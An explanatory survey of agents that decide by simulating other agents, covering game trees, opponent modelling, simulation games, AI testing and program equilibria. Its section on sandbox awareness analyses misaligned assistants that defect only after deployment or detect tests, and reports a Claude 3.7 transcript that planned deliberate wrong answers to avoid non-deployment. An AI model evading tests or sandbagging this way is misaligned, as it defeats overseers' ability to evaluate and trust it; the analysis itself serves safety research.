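# Agents that decide by simulating other agents

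## What it means to decide by running another agent

An agent decides by simulation when it runs a copy of another agent as part of making its decision and then acts on what the copy does. For example, a chess program that has its opponent's source code can run that code on the position after each move it is considering, see how the opponent would reply, and choose its move accordingly. Researchers in computer game-playing have built programs of roughly this kind since the 1990s. Game theorists study players who can simulate one another. In decision theory, the other agent may be a predictor, a system that forecasts the choice the first agent is about to make.

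In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and selects actions, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Its policy (game theorists usually say "strategy") is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it may face. Its decision procedure is the computation that produces the choice. Two agents can have the same policy but different decision procedures. For example, one program might look up its moves in a table while another finds the same moves by search. An agent's best response to another agent's action b is the action a that gives it the highest payoff, u(a, b).

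The simulator is the agent that runs a copy of another agent. The usual alternative is direct evaluation, in which an agent scores each action by its expected result and takes the highest-scoring one, without running anyone else's decision procedure. In *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write the common form as arg max f(a), the action a that maximises some function f. Simulation also fits this form, but the agent computes f differently.

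### A small game tree

Suppose a player chooses between two moves, A and B, and a rival then replies. After A, the rival's two possible replies are worth 9 or 1 to the player. After B, they are worth 4 or 3.

| Move | Worth of the replies | Average | Worst reply | Rival errs with probability q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 or 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 + 8q |
| B | 4 or 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 + q |

A direct evaluator with no reason to favour either reply averages them and picks A, whose average is 5 against 3.5. Ballard (1983) gave game trees a type of node for this purpose, whose value is the weighted average of the values that follow it. Averaging suits dice and shuffled cards better than it suits an opponent. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) shows the difference with two versions of one puzzle. In ordinary 2048, a new numbered tile appears at random after each slide, so a program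 averages over the possible tiles. In a two-player version made for a university course, an adversary chooses the tile, so the program has to plan for the worst one.

Now suppose the first player simulates a rival that always picks the reply worst for the first player. The simulation returns 1 after A and 3 after B, so the first player chooses B. This is the minimax rule. *Minibal* (2026) states it in the standard way, with a position where the agent moves taking the maximum of the values below it and a position where the opponent moves taking the minimum.

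Whether minimax runs another agent is debatable. Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search*, present it as the procedure of a player who knows nothing about how the opponent decides. The minimum is then only a guarantee that B brings at least 3, whoever the opponent is. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes minimax as assuming that the opponent uses the same knowledge as we do, which makes the minimising step look like a copy of the player's own reasoning with the sign reversed. Both readings recommend B here, but they differ when the rival scores positions by a rule of its own. Suppose a flaw in the rival's scoring leads it to choose the reply that gives the first player 9. A player who simulates the rival using the flawed rule predicts this reply and plays A, while a player who wants the guarantee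 still plays B. Carmel and Markovitch's algorithm for the simulating player takes any model of the opponent, consisting of the opponent's evaluation function and the opponent's own model of the player, and uses it to simulate the opponent's search.

Most real rivals are neither perfect nor consistently flawed. Suppose the rival picks the reply that is worst for the agent with probability 1 − q and the other reply with probability q. Move A is then worth 1(1 − q) + 9q, or 1 + 8q, and B is worth 3(1 − q) + 4q, or 3 + q, so A is better when q exceeds 2/7. At q = 1/2 the two values are 5 and 3.5, the plain averages again, so the direct evaluator behaves exactly like a simulator whose copied rival tosses a coin. They differ in where their probabilities come from, which nobody could determine from the move alone.

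Simulating the opponent has produced real but modest gains. Reibman and Ballard (1983), in *Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents*, reported that in particular situations their alternatives to minimax helped at least as much as searching one move deeper. Donkers (2003), in *Searching with Opponent Models*, concluded after a doctoral project on the method that it was clearly less applicable than people had expected. The method can also do worse than minimax. In the tree, a simulator that expects the flawed rival but meets a sound one plays A and gets 1, while plain minimax would have secured 3.

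### Four ways to foresee a rival

The most direct way to simulate a rival is to run its actual code. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) lets one player do this in exchange for a lower payoff. The simulator learns the action that the other player will take in the real game, including the outcome of any randomisation. This is a strong assumption, and it also requires that the simulated agent be unable to tell a simulation from the real game, or at least unable to act on the difference. Access to another player's code is no longer unusual, though. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write the players' programs, and each program reads and analyses the other's code before it picks a move.

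An agent that doesn't have its rival's code can run its own reasoning on the rival's supposed beliefs and goals. This is easy to build because the agent already has the reasoning it needs. But anything the designer fails to replace stays in the copy, and the simulator's own knowledge is the easiest thing to overlook. In *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, Pynadath, Wang and Marsella (2013) measured how far such a copy can differ from the people it represents. They had 240 people negotiate with software agents over territory, in games where either talks or war could settle the split. Only the agent knew the odds and costs of battle, but it modelled each human player as having complete information and goals of the same form as its own.

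In one version the player started with 28% of the territory and could attack after the agent turned down an offer. A battle gave each side a 9% chance of taking all the territory, and the attacker lost troops that the agent valued at 2% of the territory. For someone who knows those figures, attacking is worth about 9 + 0.82 × 28 − 2, or 30 points, against 28 for not attacking. The copy therefore attacked every time, while the people attacked 43% of the time. Pynadath and colleagues could not say how much of the gap came from missing knowledge rather than different goals. The players may have underestimated their prospects in a battle whose odds they had never seen, or they may have cared more about their troops. The copy's match with the players varied across conditions, with the share of players' offers that fell within the range the agent itself would have made running from 84% in one condition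 to 21% in another.

An inaccurate copy did not always hurt the agent's results. In one of the two negotiation games, the agent won less territory the further players strayed from its expectations (a correlation of −0.46), but the other game showed no such correlation. When the copy predicted an attack that never came, the agent ended with more land. It could have gained even more, because it had been accepting offers that were attractive only if an attack was coming.

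A third approach learns a statistical model from the rival's past behaviour instead of modelling its reasoning. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model broadly as a function from some part of the observed history to a prediction about the modelled agent. The classic example is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player treats the frequencies of the other's past moves as the other's strategy. These estimates are unreliable when the sample is small. If the rival in the tree above has found the worst reply in seven of ten earlier games, the estimate of q is 0.3 and A wins, 3.4 to 3.3. If it had found the worst reply in eight, q would be 0.2 and B would win, 3.2 to 2.6. Richer models can be hard to fit. Albrecht and Stone note that fitting even a finite automaton (a machine with a limited set of internal states) to a rival's behaviour is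 NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. The forecast also fails if the rival adapts, or if its choices depend on something the modeller never recorded.

The last way is to prove facts about the rival's program without running it. For example, a short proof is enough to show that a program will make a certain move if every branch of its code ends in that move. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give each program a search routine that takes the opponent's program, a statement about it and a length limit k. The routine returns "true" exactly when the formal system contains a proof of the statement no longer than k. If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, a successful search establishes what the opponent will do. A failed search leaves the question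 open, since the shortest proof may be longer than k. Duclaux and colleagues see simulation and proof as closely related, because a completed run proves what the program does. In practice they differ because a proof can exist even when a run would never finish.

All four methods depend on how much of the rival is visible, which is often not much. For example, a company may let others query its model but keep the weights private. Duclaux and colleagues handle this by giving each program a belief, which is a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. If the belief puts all its probability on the opponent's actual program, this is equivalent to full access to the opponent's code. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, it gives the program no information, and the player is back to picking an ordinary action.

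Only some of these methods put a copy of the rival inside the simulator. Running the rival's code creates a copy, and running one's own reasoning in the rival's place creates a less exact one. A proof involves no copy. Among learned models, a table of frequencies contains nothing like the rival's reasoning, but a large network that reproduces the rival's choices across thousands of situations is hard to distinguish from an approximate copy.

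### What the simulator does with the answer

A simulator can run the same copy and make different choices, depending on what it assumes the copy's output varies with. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
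| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other does, 5 against 3 or 1 against 0, and yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Suppose a simulator treats the copy's output as a fixed fact about the world. Its best response is to defect whether the copy cooperates (for a payoff of 5) or defects (for a payoff of 1). The simulation is therefore useless, because the player would have defected without it. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, knowing the rival's throw wins every round. Kovařík and colleagues treat the output as fixed, so their simulator always plays a best response to the action it has learned. They grant that this limits their results, since it rules out a simulator that threatens to punish certain actions even when doing so lowers its own payoff. Under this treatment, the simulated player resembles a first mover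 making a commitment, a choice fixed in advance so that others must respond to it.

A simulator can instead treat the output as a reply to its own action. It then runs the copy once for each action, with that action as input, as the first player did in the game tree. In a prisoner's dilemma where the rival sees the simulator's move and makes the same one, cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 1, so the simulator cooperates. The payoff table is the same as before, but the dependence, the way one agent's choice varies with another's, has changed.

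One agent's choice can also depend on another's whole policy, including what the other would have done in situations that never came up. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards an honest estimate, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it and Bob has no other clue, p is 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. Considering only this draw, she should show the card. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will conclude that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing any card costs her 25 cents.

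If Alice runs a copy of Bob to find out what he will say, she has to give the copy her rule, not just her move, because Bob's estimate depends on what she would have done with the other card. Updateless decision theory, a proposal that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, tells her to do whatever her earlier self would have committed to, which is to hide the low card. The obvious objection is that she already holds a low card and will play only once, so hiding it loses her 25 cents. The case for hiding it anyway depends on how well Bob can work out her rule, and if he can't, she might as well show the card. Comparing rules, or policies, also takes more computation as the number of possible observations grows. With two actions, there are four policies for two possible cards and 1,024 for ten possible observations.

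### Limited room for copies

A person playing a video game can, in principle, hold the whole game in mind and work out what every button press would do. Demski and Garrabrant contrast this player with an embedded agent, which is part of the world it acts on. The embedded agent is smaller than its world and cannot store a full model of it. A full model would have to include the agent, and that part alone would be as big as the agent.

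A program that runs another from start to finish and then does anything with the result takes more steps than the program it ran. Two programs therefore cannot each run the other in full, and if they try, they call each other without end. A program can store complete source code, including its own, so the difficulty lies in running it. Agents can avoid this problem by using a rougher simulation, by proving how the other agent will behave instead of running it, or by using some form of grounding, a rule that lets the chain of simulations stop.

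Running even a rough copy of another agent takes computing time away from the agent's own search. In *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020), a planning program for a simple war game modelled its opponent with its own algorithm and built a second search tree for the opponent's moves. Adding an opponent model of any type roughly doubled the running time, because in that game that time rises with the number of decisions the program has to play through.

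A subtler problem arises when the copied rival has an accurate model of the simulator, because the simulator may then learn its own choice from the copy before making it. An agent that is certain it will not take an action gives that action probability zero, so calculating the expected result of taking it involves dividing zero by zero. Agents that reason by proof have a worse version of the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and that takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more. Given enough search time, it finds a proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing, so it takes the $5. The statement it proved is logically true, because the agent does not take the $10 and anything follows from a false premise.

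### Two questions about any simulator

We can test how the simulated copy affects an agent's choice by removing it, or replacing it with a different rival, and seeing whether the agent acts differently. In the game tree, replacing the averages with a hostile rival changes the choice from A to B. In the prisoner's dilemma, a copy whose output the simulator treats as fixed doesn't change the choice, however accurate the copy is.

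The other question is whose goals the choice expresses. The hostile copy in the tree searches for the lowest number, but it runs inside an agent that seeks the highest. If the rival is instead helpful and always picks the reply best for the simulator, the values become 9 for A and 4 for B, and the simulator plays A with its own goal unchanged. Someone who saw only the move might think the simulator chose B out of timidity, and someone who found the code that searches for low scores might mistake the rival's aim for the simulator's. The simulator's goal and its copy of the rival are easy to separate in a tree this small, but much harder to separate when the simulator has learned the copy from data, or when the rival knows it will be simulated and chooses its behaviour accordingly.

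## A saver who can simulate the AI she may hire

Alice has $100k in savings that earn no interest, and she is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50k profit, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off all $150k. Kovařík and colleagues use this game, a variant of one that economists introduced in 1995, to work out what happens when one player can simulate another who knows they may be simulated. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

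| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the AI, Bobble gets $150k if the AI defects and $25k if it cooperates. If d is the probability that the AI defects, trusting it is worth 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d thousand dollars to Alice, so she should walk out whenever d is above 20%. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, Alice walks out and each side misses a gain of $25k.

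### Why both sides randomise

Bobble now shares part of the AI's source code. Alice can pay a programmer $7k to run the AI in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and find out whether it will cooperate. She then trusts the AI if it will and walks out if it won't.

This still doesn't make cooperation reliable. If the AI always cooperated, Alice would trust it without paying $7k to simulate it, and Bobble would then do better by telling it to defect. An equilibrium with some trust requires both sides to randomise, and a player will only randomise between options with equal expected payoffs.

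If the AI defects with probability d, trusting it blindly is worth 25 − 125d to Alice. Simulating it is worth 25(1 − d) − 7, or 18 − 25d, because she loses only the programmer's fee against a defecting AI. The two are equal when d = 7/100, so the AI must defect with that probability.

A cooperating AI earns Bobble 25 whether or not Alice simulates it. A defecting AI earns Bobble 150 if Alice trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates it. If she trusts blindly with probability t, the two AIs earn Bobble the same on average when 150t = 25, so t is 1/6 and Alice simulates with probability 5/6.

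When d = 0.07, Alice's expected gain over walking out is $16.25k, and Bobble's gain is $25k. Their combined gain is $8.75k less than the $50k that reliable cooperation would bring. About $5.8k of the shortfall goes to programmers, and the other $2.9k is profit lost when Alice catches a defecting AI and walks out.

The old outcome is still possible. If Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, the chance of finding a cooperative one isn't worth $7k, so she walks out without simulating. Bobble then gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to change. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, so simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

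Alice is indifferent between simulating and not simulating, so she also may not simulate exactly five times in six. The figure is easier to understand as the share of savers who simulate when many deal with Bobble. If fewer did, Bobble would gain by defecting more often, and more savers would then find simulation worth the fee.

### What a simulation is worth

The same construction works for any two-player game. Kovařík and colleagues define a simulation game as the original game plus one extra action, "simulate", for the simulator. If the rival plays b, simulating gives her the payoff from her best response to b, minus a cost c, and the rival gets its own payoff from that response. In Alice's game, this adds a row to the table in which Alice gets 18 and the AI gets 25 if it cooperates, and Alice gets −7 and the AI gets 0 if it defects. The set-up resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about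 how to choose when a predictor has already forecast the choice. But philosophers usually give the predictor a fixed rule, whereas Alice decides whether to simulate.

The value of information of simulating is the difference between what the simulator expects if she sees the rival's action before choosing and the best she can expect without seeing it. If the rival plays each action b with probability π(b), this is

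VoI = Σ π(b) · max u(a, b) − max Σ π(b) · u(a, b),

where the sums run over the rival's actions b and each maximum is over the simulator's actions a. For Alice it is 25(1 − d) minus the larger of 25 − 125d and 0. That comes to 100d as long as d is at most 20%, and to 25(1 − d) after that. A simulation is worth nothing if she is already sure what the AI will do, and its value peaks at $20k, when d is 20%. She would never pay more than that.

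If the saver simulates only some of the time, the AI must be defecting at a rate that makes the information worth exactly what the simulation costs. If the information were worth less, she would never simulate, and if it were worth more, she always would. This is why the AI defects 7% of the time when a simulation costs $7k. Other prices give the following equilibria.

| Cost of simulating | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's gain | Bobble's gain |
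|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1k | 1% | 5/6 | $23.75k | $25k |
| $7k | 7% | 5/6 | $16.25k | $25k |
| $15k | 15% | 5/6 | $6.25k | $25k |

Alice still simulates at a rate of 5/6 as simulation gets cheaper. In equilibrium, her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent, and the price doesn't affect which rate does that because Bobble doesn't pay for the simulation. The price instead changes how often Bobble defects. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Every game has a finite number of threshold prices, and as the price moves between two neighbouring thresholds, there is an equilibrium in which the simulator's probabilities stay constant and the simulated player's change linearly with the price.

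How often Alice pays for a simulation depends only on Bobble's payoffs, so her rate of five times in six doesn't show that she is cautious or that programmers are cheap. If a successful theft were worth 250 to Bobble instead of 150, Alice would simulate nine times in ten, even with the same goals and the same price for a simulation.

### Free simulation and the advantage of moving first

Now suppose Alice is paid a little to simulate. Simulating is then better than her other actions whatever Bobble does, so she always simulates and plays a best response. Bobble's choice is now a commitment, which puts it in the position of the leader in a Stackelberg game. When simulation is free but not subsidised, the same outcome is an equilibrium, but there can be other equilibria with less simulation.

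In Alice's game this helps both sides, because Bobble had no other way to make a believable promise. Kovařík and colleagues call a game a generalised trust game if letting the simulated player commit first would leave both players better off than in any equilibrium of the original game. They prove that in such games, except some with ties, allowing simulation at a low enough cost always creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the old ones.

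In other games, the simulator is better off if the rival can't commit. In the commitment game below, the simulator chooses the row and her payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player prefers Left whatever the simulator does, because it pays 3 rather than 2 if she plays Up and 1 rather than 0 if she plays Down. The simulator's best response to Left is Down, so she gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If she always simulates, she will answer Left with Down, which gives the column player 1, and Right with Up, which gives the column player 2. The column player therefore plays Right, and the simulator gets 1 instead of 2.

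The loss is certain only if simulation is subsidised. If simulation is free or has a positive cost, the old equilibrium remains, because a simulator who is sure that her rival will play Left learns nothing by simulating and can just play Down. But when simulation is free, that equilibrium is fragile. If there is any chance that the rival will play Right by mistake, simulating is strictly better than not simulating, and a rival who expects her to simulate will play Right on purpose. A small positive cost doesn't remove the bad outcome. At a cost of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which she simulates half the time, the rival plays Left 5% of the time, and she gets 0.95 on average.

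She could avoid this if she could convince her rival that she would never look. Threatening to answer Right with Down would also work, because the rival would then get 0 for playing Right and 1 for Left. But she would lose a point by carrying out the threat, and the model rules out such threats. A simulator with a reputation to protect might reasonably behave differently, so the result applies to simulators who can't commit themselves in advance.

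### When the players' interests conflict

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, being able to simulate never hurts the simulator. If she would get v in equilibrium without simulation, she gets at least v in every equilibrium with it, whatever the price, and her rival gets at most −v. Suppose both players pick a number from 1 to 10, and the simulator wins $1 if the numbers match and loses $1 if they don't. Without simulation, she loses 80 cents a round on average. If each simulation costs 50 cents, she simulates every time and wins $1, for a net gain of 50 cents a round. Her rival would prefer simulation to be as expensive as possible.

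Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two people can start a company that earns each of them 100. One then puts his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it, but with 456,976 possibilities she would almost certainly fail and lose 999 by going to jail. She wouldn't try, so they start the company. But if she can simulate him for less than the 100 she would gain by stealing, she can learn the password and take the money. He foresees this and refuses to join her, so both get nothing.

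In some games, both players gain only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive. Kovařík and colleagues combine the joint company with a guessing game that heavily favours Bob, and let Bob choose which one he and Alice play. If Alice can't simulate him, he picks the guessing game, so she stays away. If she can simulate him for free, he expects to lose at guessing and to be robbed in the company, so he stays away. At a price of 101, simulating is worthwhile for Alice as a guard against the guessing game, but not just to steal Bob's 100. She simulates about a quarter of the time and he nearly always picks the company, so she gains roughly 100 and he gains roughly 75.

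### A rival with its own dice

So far the simulator has known exactly what her rival will do, even when the rival decides at random. That is hard if the rival draws its random numbers from a physical device that nobody can copy. A sequel, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), studies a simulator who learns only the probabilities. She learns nothing useful by simulating a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. But if the robot's owner picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, simulating the chosen robot still tells her the throw. So the owner can control how much a simulation reveals by choosing whether the robot randomises its throw or he randomises his choice of robot.

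In this version of the trust game, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100k. If it cooperates, each of them gains 20. If it defects, it takes her 100. A simulation costs 2. If the robot cooperates with probability p, trusting it is worth 20p − 100(1 − p) to Alice, which is positive when p is above 100/120, or 83.3%. She needs p to be at least 85% to recover the cost of simulating as well, but once she has paid that cost, she will trust any robot above 83.3%. Bob therefore has no reason to build a better robot than that. Alice can see that a simulation would never pay for itself, so she doesn't run one. Bob then has no reason to build a cooperative robot, and she walks out as before.

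Kovařík and colleagues generalise this failure to every game in which the simulated player sees the simulator's action before choosing its own. They assume that the simulated player never chooses a reply when another would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

The result changes if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose she can route the money through a safer bank that reduces the profit, so that cooperation brings each side 10 and defection costs her only 25, which goes to Bob. The robot can't tell whether she has trusted it fully or partially. Alice now prefers full trust to partial trust only if 20p − 100(1 − p) is at least 10p − 25(1 − p), which requires p to be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob lowers p below this, she switches to partial trust and he earns less, so he has a reason not to. At that level, trusting the robot is worth about 5.9 to Alice.

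In equilibrium, both sides again randomise. Bob usually submits the 88.2% robot but sometimes submits one that always defects. Alice either pays 2 to simulate the robot or partially trusts it without simulating. Simulating saves her 25 if the robot always defects, so she is indifferent when Bob submits that robot 2/25, or 8%, of the time. Bob is indifferent when Alice simulates about 31% of the time. Alice gains about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, where both had nothing before. The split is much less even than in the game with Bobble because Bob can now make his best robot just cooperative enough to be trusted.

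Both players can also be better off when the simulator knows less. In the password example, a simulator who sees only probabilities learns that her partner's password is random. She can't use that to steal his money, so he can safely start the company with her. Kovařík and colleagues use a similar idea to show that in some games, simulation helps both players if it reveals only the probabilities, but not if it reveals the exact action.

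There is probably no quick test that works for all games to tell whether adding simulation will help. In the sequel, deciding whether simulation creates an equilibrium better than all the old ones is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem), whether "better" means better for both players, for one of them, or for their total payoff. The 2023 model has a similar hardness result. It also has a fast method for finding every equilibrium when simulation is cheap and the payoffs have no special structure, but judging whether simulation helps also requires the equilibria of the game without it.

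### An AI that notices the sandbox

A third kind of simulator can run the AI as often as she likes, but each run makes fresh random draws, so she sees neither the AI's probabilities nor the draw that will count. The sequel leaves repeated samples to future work. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses such a case. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, deploys it only if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant has goals its developers didn't intend, in this case to write insecure code once deployed. If it can't tell tests from real use, it has to choose a single probability p of defecting for both.

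Suppose the assistant gains 1 from each defection in real use and nothing from complying or from being rejected. It then maximises (1 − p)^1000 × p, and the best p is 1/1001. It passes all the tests about 37% of the time and then writes about ten pieces of insecure code. With ten times as many tests, it would still pass about 37% of the time but would write only about one. More testing therefore reduces the damage without catching more bad assistants. Similarly, cheaper simulation made Bobble's AI defect less often without changing how often Alice simulated it. If the assistant gains even a hundredth as much from complying in real use as from defecting, its best choice is never to defect. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes similar tests as both screening out misaligned agents and disciplining the ones that remain.

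All of this depends on the AI being unable to tell when it is in a simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the same assumption about agents that simulate each other. In Bobble's game, even a small chance of detection breaks the result. Suppose Bobble can build an AI that cooperates if it notices it is in a simulation and otherwise defects. It notices a simulation with probability r and never mistakes the real job for one. Even if Alice simulates every time, this AI fools her with probability r and earns Bobble 150r on average, while an honest AI earns him 25. Once r is above 1/6, Bobble prefers the dishonest AI however often Alice simulates. Alice can foresee this, so she walks out.

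Such an AI doesn't need to be clever. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and switch temporarily to a cleaner mode. A language model can recognise a test without being programmed to. In one transcript that Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 had read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics, and submitted the correct ones. This is a single example, and recognising the test made the model behave better, but it shows that the assumption can fail.

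Partial awareness has less obvious effects. In another model, Kovařík and colleagues let the assistant sometimes find unmistakable proof that it is in a test, or that it is in real use. If it usually finds proof when it is in real use, finding none suggests a test. A misaligned assistant may then do best to comply until it sees proof of real use, and only then defect. It passes every test, so adding more tests makes no difference. If it usually finds proof when it is in a test, finding none suggests real use, and the assistant may do best to defect whenever it sees no proof. Tests in which it finds no proof can then catch it.

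Alice also has to be sure that she is simulating the right program. Bobble could send her fake source code, or change the AI after she has looked at it. Even an honest company may keep its code private to protect its trade secrets, and Alice would again have to choose between trusting the AI without checking it and not hiring it.

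## Two programs that simulate each other in the prisoner's dilemma

Alice could simulate Bobble's AI, but the AI couldn't simulate her. If each side can simulate the other, neither moves first, and the obvious approach, running the other's code to see what it will do, never produces an answer. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) describe two charitable funds that each have a final $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean their streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and because each fund gets more by cleaning its streets whatever the other does, both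 clean their streets.

Now suppose each fund leaves the decision to open-source software. The funds are playing a program game, in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs an action, and the actions determine the payoffs. McAfee described such a game in 1984, and Howard described another in 1988. In 2004 Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for programs that are best responses to each other. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, but other pairs of programs now are too.

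*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's theorem that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, that minimum is 1. Mutual cooperation meets this condition, and so does an unequal arrangement in which one player always cooperates and averages 1.5, while the other cooperates half the time and averages 4.

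### Copying the opponent's move

A natural program for a cooperative but cautious player simulates the opponent's program and copies its move. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. But if both players submit this program, each copy simulates the other without end and neither outputs a move. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy the rule, and the rule provides no way to choose between them.

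Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, from 2019, adds one line. As Conitzer and Oesterheld give it, the program is:

```
FairBot(own program, opponent's program):
    with probability ε: return Cooperate
    otherwise: return what the opponent's program does against this one
```

Suppose Ann and Ben both submit this program with ε = 0.05. Ann's program makes a random draw and lands in the 95% case, so it runs a copy of Ben's. That copy makes its own draw and runs a copy of Ann's program. This second copy draws the 5% case and returns "cooperate" without running anything. The copy of Ben's program returns the same move, and so does Ann's program. Ben's program runs its own chain of simulations with separate draws.

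A chain ends after d nested simulations with probability ε(1 − ε)^d, and the average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. When ε is 0.05, the average is 19, one chain in twenty contains no simulation, and about 0.6% contain a hundred or more. Every chain ends with probability 1, and it can only end at the line that returns "cooperate". Since every level above copies the result, both players always cooperate. If that line returned "defect" instead, both would always defect.

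### When neither player gains by switching

Suppose Ben keeps FairBot and Ann switches to a program that always defects. With probability ε, Ben's program cooperates without simulating Ann's. Otherwise it simulates her program and defects. Ann gets 5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε on average, which is no better than the 3 she got before switching if ε is at most 1/2.

Ann can do better by defecting only some of the time. Whatever program she submits, it defects against FairBot with some overall probability q. Ben's program sees a separate run of hers with fresh random draws, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)q, independently of what her program does in the real game. Her expected payoff is

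3 + 2q − 3(1 − ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

The 2q is her gain from defecting, and the next term is her loss when Ben's program defects. The last term adjusts for both defecting at once, and it hardly matters when q is small. A small amount of defection therefore earns her more when 2 is greater than 3(1 − ε), that is, when ε is above 1/3. At ε = 0.4, for example, a program that always defects earns 2.6, but one that defects one time in six earns about 3.02. When ε is at most 1/3, no program earns more than 3 against FairBot, so the two FairBots are in equilibrium.

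Within that limit, a smaller ε reduces FairBot's losses to defectors but increases running time. At ε = 1/3, a chain contains two simulations on average, but a constant defector gets 2.33 points against FairBot, which gets 0.67. At ε = 0.05, the defector gets 1.2 and FairBot 0.95, close to the 1 point each would get from mutual defection.

As in Alice's game, the simulated program must behave as it would in the real game. Here it must also halt, because if it looped forever when simulated, FairBot would too, and Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined in such cases. Ben's program must also have access to the code that will actually play. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player could always swap in a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes, the pure equilibria lead to the same outcomes as in the original game. For the prisoner's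 dilemma, that means mutual defection.

### Checking for identical code

The oldest cooperative program reads the opponent's code without running it. It cooperates if that code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and a player who switches to any other program gets a payoff of at most 1.

This equilibrium is fragile because the program responds to the text of the opponent's code, not its behaviour. If one author adds a space or renames a variable, the two programs defect on each other. The two charities would have this problem from the start, since each fund's software would need its own code for the causes it supports. The program also defects against one that always cooperates. It defects against FairBot too, and FairBot, which finds this out by simulating it, defects in return.

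### Searching for a proof

A third kind of program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The version that Duclaux and colleagues study, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches with a proof length limit of k, cooperates if it finds a proof, and otherwise defects. It always halts because the search has a limit, and it never cooperates with a program that defects against it because the formal system proves only true statements.

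Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This result is less obvious because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. That might seem to leave them without a starting point, which is why pure copying fails.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, write it as

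□(□P → P) → □P,

where □P means that the formal system proves P. In words, if the system can prove that P would be true if it were provable, then it can prove P itself.

Let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If a short enough proof of P exists, the search finds it and the program cooperates, so P is true. The system can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. The search finds that proof and both programs cooperate. This form of the theorem doesn't limit the length of the proofs, so a program with a limited search needs a version with a length limit, and k has to be large.

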